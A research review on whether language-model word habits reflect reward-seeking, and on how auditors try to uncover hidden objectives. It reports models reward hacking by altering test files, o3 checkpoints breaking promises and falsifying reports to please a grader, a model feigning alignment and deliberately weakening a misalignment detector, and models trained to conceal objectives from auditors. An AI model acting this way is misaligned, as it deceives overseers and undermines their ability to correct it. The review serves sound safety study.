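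Most of these studies used behaviours that researchers had planted, whereas nobody intended the goblins. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, came closer to the accidental case by using 213 models that other people had fine-tuned for various purposes. They trained adapters to report whether the fine-tuning had made a model more or less willing to help with various kinds of harmful request. The adapters also worked to some extent on new models and new kinds of request. But an auditor looking for an unknown word habit can't tell the model what to report on, as these researchers could by asking about violence or cybercrime.

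Kane and colleagues propose a test that doesn't rely on self-report. They train a model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour, but let the training change only a small part of the adjustable weights. A model that already has the tendency should learn the behaviour more easily. When training could change only 5 per cent of those weights, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B still learned to claim falsely that it had run code, and the effect was about 64 per cent as strong as when all of them could change. Under the same limit, it did not learn to lash out at users or recommend hard drugs at all. An earlier search had found that the model sometimes made the false claims, but no sign of the other two behaviours. An auditor still has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it.

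### What a failed report shows about a hidden objective

Training changes a model's weights whether or not the model can describe the result, so a failure to report a habit doesn't show how the model learned it, whether it serves a goal, or whether the model is hiding anything. Agarwal's models, for example, failed to list the banned ingredients even though nobody had trained them to keep the ban secret.

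A denial is evidence against a hidden objective only to the extent that a model with that objective would have admitted it. Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden objective, and that one in twenty models with one would admit it when asked. If models without the objective never claim to have it, a denial lowers the auditor's estimate only to about 9.5 per cent. The auditor can find out how often models admit a hidden objective only by testing the questions on models known to have one. This test applies Shanks and St John's sensitivity criterion to models. The results from Shenoy and colleagues are discouraging because their model never stated its main objective, even with an adapter.

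An admission needs checking too. The same team tested an adapter on two models that other researchers had trained to underperform deliberately. The adapter described behaviour of that kind in 33 per cent of its answers about those models, but also in 16 per cent of its answers about models with other flaws. One such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is underperforming on purpose. An admission is more useful if the original model doesn't make it and it predicts something the auditor can measure. For example, if a model reports that it calls software faults goblins but never calls people goblins, the auditor can count how often it does each.

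## Does a rewarded habit amount to a goal?

A model may write "goblin" too often without any goal, just because training made the word more likely, or it may do so because it expects its grader to like the word. Counting how often the word appears or asking the model to explain the habit cannot settle which is true. In 2026, researchers tried a more direct method. They changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed.

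### Turner's argument

When a system trained by reinforcement learning receives a reward, the training program strengthens whatever produced the reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into the system. A system can collect a great deal of reward this way without representing reward at all. Many people used to expect such systems to come to want reward, but Turner argued that this misunderstands what reward does.

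Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens what the robot was doing at the time, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. If the robot later works out what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because no earlier reward followed a thought about the button. We would not expect a robot that had always worked in a blue room to want blue walls, and Turner thinks a desire for reward needs as much explaining.

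Turner disputes the argument that selecting systems that earn high reward should produce systems that want reward. Training, Turner argues, selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the object a robot is rewarded for reaching is also the only red object around, a robot that heads for red things scores as well as one that wants reward. Similarly, Dulany's speakers listed jewels and heard murmurs meant to reward plural nouns.

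Under Turner's definition, a "reward optimizer" must reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. A model's habit of mentioning goblins falls far short of meeting this definition.

The argument is weaker for language models than for the robot. A language model is trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have a guess about the grader that an update can strengthen. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that the essay didn't analyse this case.

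Varied training may also favour guessing what the grader rewards. Suppose training covers a thousand kinds of task, and the grader has a different quirk in each. A habit that exploits one quirk earns extra reward in only one kind of task, while a general habit of working out what the grader rewards could earn it in all of them. Turner concedes that varied tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, but replies that they would strengthen doing the tasks just as much. Only experiments can show which effect is stronger.

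People also disagree about how widely the argument applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's objection that many reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. Turner later limited the claim to policy gradient methods that learn without planning. Developers commonly train language models with such methods, so the narrower claim still covers the case that matters here.

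### Where the likeness to the old dispute ends

Turner's account resembles the behaviourists' view that Greenspoon's murmur automatically made speakers say more plural nouns, while reward-seeking resembles Dulany's view that speakers acted on a guess about what the experimenter wanted.

The psychologists, however, disagreed about whether automatic strengthening happened. In a language model it certainly happens, because the training program carries it out, but what it strengthens is an open question. After a rewarded answer about goblins, an update could strengthen the word "goblin", the playful style, or a prediction about the grader that the model made before choosing the word. Automatic strengthening can therefore produce a reward-seeker, so evidence for one account isn't evidence against the other.

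The timing also differs. Greenspoon's speakers learned and acted in the same few minutes, so someone could form a theory halfway through and use it immediately. *Two notions of a goal* points out that learning and acting happen at different times in a system whose training has ended. Such a system can still act on what it learned about graders during training.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this may not be a better record of intentions than Dulany's questionnaires, because a model may fit its reasoning around a response that reward has already made likely. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a short set of rules, including one against causing serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. By the end, it answered them about as often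 as a copy that had never learned the rules.

The two copies gave different reasons, though. Before 92 per cent of its harmful answers, the rule-trained model argued that its rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The other copy did so before only 34 per cent. Since both ended up behaving alike, the reward probably produced the behaviour, and the rule-trained model adapted its arguments to fit. Greenspoon had suspected much the same of speakers who looked back over their words and described them as following a rule.

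### Two copies with opposite beliefs

If a model acts on a belief about its grader, changing that belief should change how the model acts. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research built a test on this idea in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour.

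Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be the simplest approach, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise that it is being tested. When the researchers tried such prompts, GPT-5.5 in one transcript treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred.

They therefore used *synthetic document finetuning*, in which a model trains on invented documents that treat some claim as true, much as it first trained on text from the web. One of their tests concerned list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python. The alternative is a longer loop, and neither is more correct. The test has four steps:

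1. The researchers describe a world in which OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to comprehensions, while users prefer loops.
2. A language model breaks this description into separate facts and expands them into news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents, about 4,600 for each party's preference.
3. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents and another on a matching set in which the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.
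4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how many of each copy's solutions use comprehensions.

None of the documents shows a model obeying the grader, since the copies might simply imitate it. The result is

grader gap = A − B

where A is the rate of comprehensions in the copy that learned that the grader likes them, and B is the rate in the copy that learned that the grader dislikes them. If A is 80 per cent and B is 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties should have a gap near zero, and a model that sides with users should have a negative one.

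The researchers usually report the gap in log odds, because a rate that starts near zero or 100 per cent has little room to move in one direction. Greenspoon had the same problem when he rewarded words that were already common.

### Why the grader needs an opponent

Højmark and colleagues first changed a model's beliefs about only one party at a time. This test failed because it could not separate two motives. A model that learns the grader likes comprehensions might start writing them to get a high score, or because it infers that users like them too and wants to help. The researchers call this inference from the grader's preferences to the users' *belief transfer*.

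Researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then had it read documents about an invented European law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions to please them. Its use of comprehensions shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the shift couldn't show whom the model was trying to please.

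When the model learns that users want the opposite of what the grader rewards, writing comprehensions earns reward at the users' expense, so helpfulness no longer explains the habit. Reading thousands of documents about comprehensions may also make the model more likely to write them, and comparing two copies of the model helps with this problem too. Both copies read about comprehensions and loops, so subtracting one copy's result from the other's should remove most of that effect.

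The researchers set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented European law in turn, and also set these three against one another. If a model merely became more responsive to every kind of authority, all the gaps should grow, including those that don't involve the grader.

### Changes during o3's training

The team applied the test to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model. These checkpoints came from a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The team trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of three points of code style, six pairs of parties and both directions of belief.

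Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the grader opposed. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some longer ones.

Code style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one evaluation, a model has to promise its supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

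| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task multiplied the late checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise by about 68, but only about doubled the early checkpoint's odds. A second evaluation, which tempted models to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

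The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before reading any documents, so the documents did not turn an honest model into a dishonest one. The striking change was the fall to 9 per cent in a copy that had learned that the grader wanted honesty and the leadership did not. A model that followed its developers' wishes would have broken the promise more often.

The results also don't meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because a model that breaks its promise still finishes the task. A few transcripts come closer to meeting it. In one, a user asked for a random odd number, stray text suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint answered 4. On evaluations designed to expose reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints took the action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts. That rate is worrying, but such an optimizer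 would take that action reliably.

### Checking the test on known cases

Nobody knew in advance how strongly o3 sought reward, so Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models whose preferences they had set. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the party it had learned to please. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

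The original gpt-oss-120b also favoured the grader, and training to please users moved the gap towards users. The test therefore seems better for comparing two versions of a model than for determining whether a single model favours the grader or users.

A more independent check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks. These models had learned to reward hack, which means exploiting a flaw in the grader to score well instead of doing the task as intended. They did this by altering the files that tested their code. For comprehensions on short tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the reward-hacking version. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

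A narrow habit of altering test files wouldn't explain this, since the documents described code style and never mentioned that exploit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, stresses that reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model might always mark difficult tests as "skip" without considering who grades them. A reward-seeker might never misbehave, because it expects good behaviour to score well. The 86-point gap suggests that the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b had learned something broader than a habit of altering test files.

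Yudelson and Ivanov trained the same two original models to reward hack and reached a more modest conclusion in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. Their models carried many exploits over to new tasks, but often tried one idea and stopped. In a maze task, for instance, the models could have found and exploited the file that calculated the reward, but they rarely looked. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had learned a "toolkit" of exploits and only a light drive to use them.

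The two findings may be compatible. Højmark's test gives the model a belief about what the grader likes and measures how readily it complies, while the maze measures how much effort the model will make to find out what the grader likes. A model could comply readily and still make very little effort to find out, much as one of Greenspoon's speakers might have said plural nouns on request without spending the session searching for a rule.

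### What the test can miss

A gap of zero would be hard to interpret. It might mean that a model has no goal of satisfying its grader, or only that it didn't recall the documents. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training repeatedly before the method worked, and even then some copies seldom recalled the documents during complicated tasks.

Implanted beliefs can also be shallower than they look. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favorably and defended it in debate. The documents were supposed to stop the model from becoming broadly misaligned once it learned to hack, but it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on them.

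In the same study, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did shape the model's later behaviour as intended. The model hadn't learned that link before, and Jose and Stastny conclude that the method adds new associations more easily than it overrides old ones. An invented preference for double quotation marks is mostly new to the model, so the tests of code style are probably more reliable than a test that had to reverse something the model had learned from millions of pages.

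The test also can't show why a model wants to please its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or want to avoid changes to another goal it has. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that training could favour related goals, such as wanting to be deployed regardless of reward. It warns that models seeking influence would be harder to notice than models seeking reward.

### Trying it on a word

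Højmark and colleagues did not test word choice, and nobody else seems to have published such a test. The closest is their test of the choice between single and double quotation marks, which is as trivial as most word habits. The late o3 checkpoints increasingly followed the grader on such choices, which suggests that a reward-seeking model might adjust its vocabulary too.

To test the goblin habit, one copy of the model would read that the grader rewards creature metaphors while users prefer plain names for faults. The other would read the reverse. Both would then explain memory leaks and failed builds, and the researchers would count how often each copy mentioned goblins.

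The size of the gap wouldn't be enough to explain the habit, because a strongly reward-seeking model with no particular tendency to mention goblins might start doing so after reading that the grader likes them. The rate in the copy that believes the grader dislikes goblins is more useful. Suppose the original model mentions goblins in 40 per cent of playful answers. If the rate in that copy is still 38 per cent, the habit hardly depends on beliefs about the grader. If it falls to 3 per cent, most of the habit depends on those beliefs, provided that the documents haven't suppressed the word in some other way.

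Testing word habits raises practical problems that testing code style mostly avoids. Nearly every Python program involves a choice of quotation marks, but few answers have an obvious reason to mention a goblin. An 80 per cent chance of telling a rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.3 per cent would require about 8,000 answers from each copy. Using prompts that already bring out the habit would be easier. The two sets of documents would also have to contain "goblin" equally often, because a model that learns to predict a text full of goblins becomes more likely to write the word, regardless of the text's claims about graders.

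Researchers could check that the documents had worked by including a grader's preference about quotation marks in the same set. If the model changed its quotation marks to suit the grader but kept mentioning goblins, that would be good evidence that the goblins are a fixed habit inside a reward-seeking model.

### Do small exploits grow into larger ones?

Even a habit with no goal behind it could matter if learning it changed the model in other ways. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated situations.

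*School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), is the study closest to word habits. Its tasks include a description of how a program or person will score the answer, and the scoring method has an obvious flaw. In one task, described by Khursheed and colleagues, the model writes a thank-you note that is scored by counting phrases such as "grateful", so it can score well by cramming in those phrases, whether or not the note is any good.

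Taylor's team trained models to imitate conversations in which an assistant exploited such flaws. Yudelson and Ivanov report that the models then exploited flaws in new tasks, including more realistic ones with more serious exploits. Some of the models also became misaligned in ways unrelated to scoring. Because the models learned by imitation, the study shows how examples of cheating can generalise, but not whether rewarding "grateful" would have the same effect.

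IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment that did use reward. Models wrote summaries and received more reward for using the same word sequences as a reference text. They learned to increase this reward in ways that made their summaries less useful. Across this and three other exploitable tasks, learning one exploit generally helped models use or discover others, and models trained on a cheating model's answers also cheated more.

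Anthropic's study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found much more serious effects. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a blog post that quotes the study at length, describes the design. The researchers told a model about some exploits, through synthetic documents or a prompt, and then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had actually used. One exploit makes a program exit with a success code before any test runs.

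The model learned to cheat, and at the same point in training it began to misbehave elsewhere. It considered malicious goals, cooperated with bad actors and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting its misalignment. Further training on ordinary chats made it behave well in chats, but not when it worked as an agent.

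When the training prompt presented the exploits as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour almost disappeared. This technique is called *inoculation prompting*. The exploits earned the same reward either way, so the reward alone can't have determined what the model became. It also mattered whether the model had permission to use them.

Other teams have had mixed success in reproducing these results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, worked at the UK AI Security Institute and used models that anyone can download:

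| Study | Models | Wider misbehaviour after learning to cheat | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | An Anthropic model | Strong and varied | Permission removed most of it |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, gpt-oss | Inconsistent | Permission had no clear benefit |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Clear | Permission prevented it |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, gpt-oss-120b | Almost none | Forbidding the exploits did not cause it |

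One small Olmo model shows the inconsistency in Golechha's results. It framed a colleague for breaking the rules in 65 per cent of trials where this would help to expand an AI trading programme, but gave misaligned answers to a set of general questions only 2.5 per cent of the time. A comparison model trained without working exploits also drifted somewhat towards misalignment, so cheating may not explain the whole effect.

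Yudelson and Ivanov's models discovered the exploits without documents or hints. The researchers suggest that documents about "reward hacking" may teach a model to treat many different tricks as one trait and to associate that trait with bad character. Another possibility is that a wide variety of exploits teaches separate skills, while a few repeated ones teach the model that it is a cheat. Both models became broadly misaligned after imitating bad examples, so the researchers ruled out the explanation that these models can't become misaligned in this way.

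A model can also pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to their standard questions. When they changed a remark in a prompt about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of answers were misaligned. Prompts that resembled an inoculation prompt could also bring out bad behaviour, even when they meant the opposite. A clean result on general questions therefore doesn't prove that learning an exploit had only a narrow effect.

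### Is a goblin like an exploit?

The experiments with wording give the best reason to think that using a harmless word is different from cheating on a test. Cheating seems to spread when the model treats it as something its developers wouldn't want. OpenAI's Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, and a goblin metaphor reasonably fits that request. Nothing in the published instructions would have made the word seem dishonest or forbidden, even if rewarding it was a mistake.

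The model also normally couldn't see its score. In *School of Reward Hacks*, the prompt explains how to get a high score, and the assistant puts the score ahead of writing a decent note. Without that explanation, "grateful" is just a good word for a thank-you note. Rewarding the word may still lead the model to overuse it, but the model gets less practice at noticing and exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

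Rewarding a word can still change other behavior. If training strengthens whatever the model associates with a response, rewarding "goblin" should make the model more whimsical, which fits the raccoons and trolls that OpenAI found in its data. Rewarding "You're absolutely right!" is more troubling because, if it happens often enough after users make false statements, it could strengthen a willingness to mislead people in order to please them. We can probably predict how a habit will spread better from its meaning and the situations in which it is rewarded than from how strange it looks.

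However, training on harmless subject matter can still lead to broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny, citing Woodruff (2025), list aesthetic preferences among the kinds of training that have produced emergent misalignment. A developer could also make using the word "goblin" resemble an exploit by forbidding it in training prompts while the grader continued to reward it, so that the model disobeyed its instructions each time it earned the reward. The result would be uncertain, because Yudelson and Ivanov's models went on cheating under a much sterner prohibition without becoming broadly misaligned. But the model would at least be learning that its grader rewards something its instructions forbid.

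## Can word habits lead an auditor to a hidden objective?

Højmark's team knew what it was looking for, but an auditor often knows only that a model keeps doing slightly odd things, not whether they have a common cause. To test whether people can work back from such oddities to a hidden objective, researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a secret aim and asked colleagues and outsiders to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe the exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025).

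### One aim behind 52 habits

The researchers invented an Oxford study that supposedly found 52 biases in the reward models used across the AI industry. In this story, reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, to answers that put a country's population in brackets, and to numbers with a decimal place, as in "August has 31.0 days". They gave lower scores to health advice that recommended seeing a doctor. The researchers stressed in the story that users did not share these preferences.

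The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on about 520,000 synthetic documents about the study. This taught it what reward models supposedly scored highly but hardly changed its behaviour. They then trained it to imitate answers that exploited 47 of the biases. They had produced these answers by telling the model to maximise its reward, then deleted that instruction and the model's private planning from the examples.

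In the last stage, reinforcement learning, a simulated reward model rewarded the model for exploiting any of the 47 biases and heavily penalised it for mentioning that reward models had any biases. A quarter of the prompts were attempts to get the model to reveal the biases. The model discussed them in 39 per cent of its answers to such prompts before this stage and in 3 per cent afterwards.

The finished model put chocolate in unsuitable recipes. When a user asked what wedding rings were made of, it wrote "gold (atomic number 79)". It ended answers about films by recommending more films. It had been trained on text that described reward models as giving higher scores to all three behaviors. Some of its habits involved particular words, and others involved punctuation, layout or advice. Anyone who saw only the chocolate would probably call it a word habit, and nothing in the vocabulary connects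 it to atomic numbers or films.

The habits were also fairly weak on average. The model exploited a trained bias in 37 per cent of the answers where it could, but the original Haiku already showed the same behaviour in 23 per cent, since some recipes call for chocolate anyway.

### Biases the model had only read about

A model could have 47 habits without any aim behind them, so Marks and colleagues held back five biases that the model read about but was not trained to exploit. One was a preference for colour words in Spanish answers, and another was a preference for following a requested poem with extra verses about the poem itself. The researchers removed from the imitation examples every conversation in which a held-out bias could apply, and the simulated reward model gave no points for these biases.

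| Stage of training | Trained biases exploited | Held-out biases exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Original Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitation | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The model came to exploit the held-out biases much more often, which 47 unrelated habits would not explain. In a copy trained the same way but without the documents about reward models, the rate rose only from 17 to 20 per cent. The documents therefore seem to have caused most of the increase.

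The separation was imperfect because a few examples that exploited held-out biases had slipped into the imitation data. The researchers trained another version without the imitation stage, and it too began to exploit the held-out biases. Reinforcement learning could also reward a held-out habit indirectly if it appeared in the same answer as a trained one, much as rewarding playfulness could also reinforce mentions of goblins. But most of the documents discussed a single bias. Marks and colleagues think that if the habits did tend to appear together, it was most likely because the model already associated them all with pleasing reward models.

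A second test used preferences that were absent from the model's training. The model read several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favored, for example, the word "riveting", and then answered a question about a different article. Five of the fourteen preferences were for or against a single word: "riveting", "nuanced" or "just". In other prompts, the article attributed the same preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or language learners.

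Training made the model follow preferences attributed to reward models more than those attributed to the other groups. This experiment comes closer to testing for reward-seeking in vocabulary than the experiments on code style, although it did not set reward models' preferences against users' preferences. The published scores average all fourteen preferences, so they don't show how much the word choices changed. The scores also rose somewhat in the copy that was not trained on the documents, and the researchers could not explain why.

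### How the four teams investigated

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's habit of adding verses to poems back to its beliefs about reward models, and identify more than 90 per cent of the biases.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | What led to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | 1.5 | An internal feature linked to reward-model biases |
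| 2 | Model weights and training data | 31 | A list of odd behaviours, then an internal feature |
| 3 | The same, but without sparse autoencoders | 10 | Answers that the team had started for the model |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | More than 70 | Did not find the objective |

A sparse autoencoder separates a model's internal activity into many "features", each tending to respond to a particular kind of content. Auditors work out what a feature represents by looking at the training texts that activate it most strongly.

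One researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the features that became active. One of them led to the synthetic documents within 90 minutes. This method did not rely on the model's word habits.

Team 2 provides the best example of habits leading to an objective. Its members chatted with the model and collected oddities, then found a feature that was active when the model suddenly changed course, for instance to recommend a film. Similar features led them to more examples. They then wrote a prompt listing the behaviours they had found, and the eighth most active feature represented reward-model biases. They were also lucky that 44 of the roughly 70,000 imitation examples still contained labels for the model's private planning.

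Team 3 wrote the openings of answers in which the model appeared to be reminding itself what not to mention, then had the model complete them hundreds of times. Some completions mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when a search for a fictional person, whose name the document-writing model had used repeatedly, turned up one of the documents.

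Team 4 saw strange behaviour too but identified less than 15 per cent of the habits. Without the training data, it could not rule out that someone had simply trained the model to do each odd thing. Team 4 could have found the answer by asking the model about the Oxford study by name, which would have produced a detailed description, but the team had no reason to ask.

The habits also created false leads. The model put so many atomic numbers and populations in brackets that some auditors searched them for coded messages.

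Four teams of different sizes can't reliably show which method works best. Before the game, another researcher tried an early version with the same access as Teams 1 and 2 and found nothing in nine hours, so Team 1's speed was probably unusual.

### Using a habit as a search term

All three successful teams found documents that described the biases outright. Marks and colleagues later tested how easily an auditor could find those documents by searching for a habit. Only one text in 10,000 in the data given to the teams was synthetic. Among texts containing both "Python" and "CamelCase", a style of naming variables, one in four was synthetic, compared with less than one in 400 among texts containing "movie" and "recommend".

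Searching by meaning worked better. A search for "Always writing numbers with decimal places" returned a synthetic document as the top result, but searches for the poetry habit failed. Most searches also failed when they used an example of a habit, such as a recipe with chocolate in it, instead of a description. Sparse autoencoders were more useful for examples. When the model processed the answer about wedding rings, a feature for reward-model biases ranked 18th out of a million.

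Team 1's discovery, however, did not require an autoencoder. An ordinary search by meaning with the same sentence would have ranked a synthetic document 20th.

These searches worked because the training data explained the habits. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in its data, but it did not report finding a text describing a grader that favored them. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a real objective might not be written down anywhere in the training data. An auditor could then find many examples of a habit without finding an explanation.

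### An open copy of the model

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues published *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* with a downloadable model. They used the same documents to train Llama 3.3 70B, but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization on pairs of high- and low-reward answers. The model again learned to exploit biases it had only read about, though training by imitation alone produced much less of this effect.

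The original model sometimes revealed the biases when researchers had it write the user's next message (1.2 per cent of samples) or continue a description of an assistant with strange habits (11.4 per cent). The new Llama version, after training to resist confession, almost never revealed them with either method.

Sheshadri and colleagues found one internal feature that was active when the model gave populations in brackets, added needless decimals, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. The same feature responded to the synthetic documents, which suggests a common mechanism behind habits that look unrelated. In the original Llama, the feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry and machine learning. But the researchers already knew what to look for and did not run another auditing game, so it is unclear whether someone who didn't know the hidden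 objective would have understood the feature's importance.

### Ranking the words that gained

An auditor who also has the model from before its training can look for words that have become more likely. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this without asking either model to write anything:

1. They take the openings of about 1,000 ordinary web texts that have nothing to do with the suspected training.
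2. At each of the first 30 tokens, both models give every token in the vocabulary a raw score as a possible next token.
3. For each possible token, they calculate *gain = score after training − score before training*, and keep the 100 tokens with the largest gains.
4. They count how often each token makes this list across the 30,000 positions, and rank the tokens by that count.

The method can detect changes too small to see in a model's answers. If training raised a word's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the model would still rarely write it, but the word's score would rise considerably.

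Kocher and colleagues tried the method on the Llama version of the auditing-game model. These are some of the tokens it found:

| Rank | Token | Share of positions where it was among the 100 largest gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | 60.6% |
| 5 | Kotlin | 14.9% |
| 8 | chocolate | 12.5% |
| 11 | atomic | 11.5% |
| 12 | decimal | 10.8% |
| 34 | population | 7.7% |

The full list included words related to at least a third of the 52 biases, similar to the number Shenoy's adapter had recovered. Texts in several languages yielded colour words, which matched the held-out bias about Spanish, and mathematics problems yielded "odds", which matched a bias about how to express probabilities.

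These matches are easier to make if you already know the biases. One bias was against nullable types, a feature of the Kotlin programming language, which an auditor could not infer from the word "Kotlin" alone. "Aluminum", "copper" and "calcium" also ranked highly and might have led an auditor to suspect training on metallurgy. The ranked list also contained many uninformative tokens, such as digits and the words "for" and "in".

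It is also doubtful that the words came from the habits. A model that exploits the Kotlin bias will write different Kotlin code, but the bias doesn't explain why it would mention Kotlin in the middle of an unrelated web page. Similarly, the decimal habit produces "31.0", not the word "decimal". But the synthetic documents use both words to describe the biases. Much of the list probably reflects the documents the model was trained on, and "AI" would be near the top whether or not the model had learned to seek high scores from reward models.

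Kocher and colleagues reported results only for the finished model, so their experiment can't separate knowledge of the biases from an aim to exploit them. Comparing that model with the copy saved after training on the documents but before the later training could help. If a word had already gained just as much in the earlier copy, its gain wouldn't be evidence about the later training.

### Does narrow training make the traces too easy to find?

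Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) object more broadly to such tests in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models that they or other researchers had trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or bad medical advice. For each model, they measured how training had changed its internal activity on the first few tokens of unrelated text. They translated the average difference into words, and also added it to the trained model's activity to see what the model would write.

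An AI agent with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of the models. The best agent that could only question the models did so for 39 per cent.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cake, a model can make slightly better predictions by treating all text as if it were about cake. When the researchers cancelled the difference inside three of the models, all three became worse at predicting their training texts. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, as overfitting would imply, but the result for the third was unclear.

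Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts greatly weakened the traces. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably name even the subject of the training texts. Broad training like that used to turn a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. A commercial model trained on thousands of kinds of task might therefore show none of the clear signs that auditors find in experimental models.

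On a set of small models trained on false facts about baking, Diff Mining found more relevant words than Minder's method at every data mixture tested, including one with two unrelated texts for every text about baking. This answers part of the objection, but a model that gets a third of its finetuning data from one invented baking technique is still trained very narrowly by commercial standards. The extra web text also made pornographic words more prominent in many cases, which could mislead an auditor.

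In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the training method more directly. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and half from conversations that demonstrated it. An AI investigator then examined each model with various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

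The most successful tool had another model write many fragments of text for the target to continue. With it, the investigator found the behaviour in more than 80 per cent of its attempts on models trained on documents. It helped much less with models trained on conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. Tools that examine internal activity also helped more with models trained on documents. Among models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the success rate from 40 to 47 per cent for those trained on documents, but left it at about 34 per cent for those trained on conversations.

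A habit learned from reward is more like one learned from conversations than one learned from documents, because the training data contains examples of the habit but no description of it. The best results from document-trained models are therefore a poor guide to how well an auditor would uncover an accidental objective.

The investigator needed no special tools to find flattery and self-promotion, which were obvious in ordinary answers. But it only had to name the behaviour, whereas Marks's teams had to explain why it occurred. A developer who notices that a model keeps mentioning goblins has already done the equivalent of the investigator's task.

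### Searches of released models

Nobody seems to have published a case in which a word habit in a released model led an auditor to a hidden objective, but comparisons of released models have found new habits. Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a version of Llama trained on the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek R1. The words that gained most included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay". This suggests that training on a style can leave word traces even when the training text has no narrow subject. The style explains these words, so there is no need to suppose a hidden objective.

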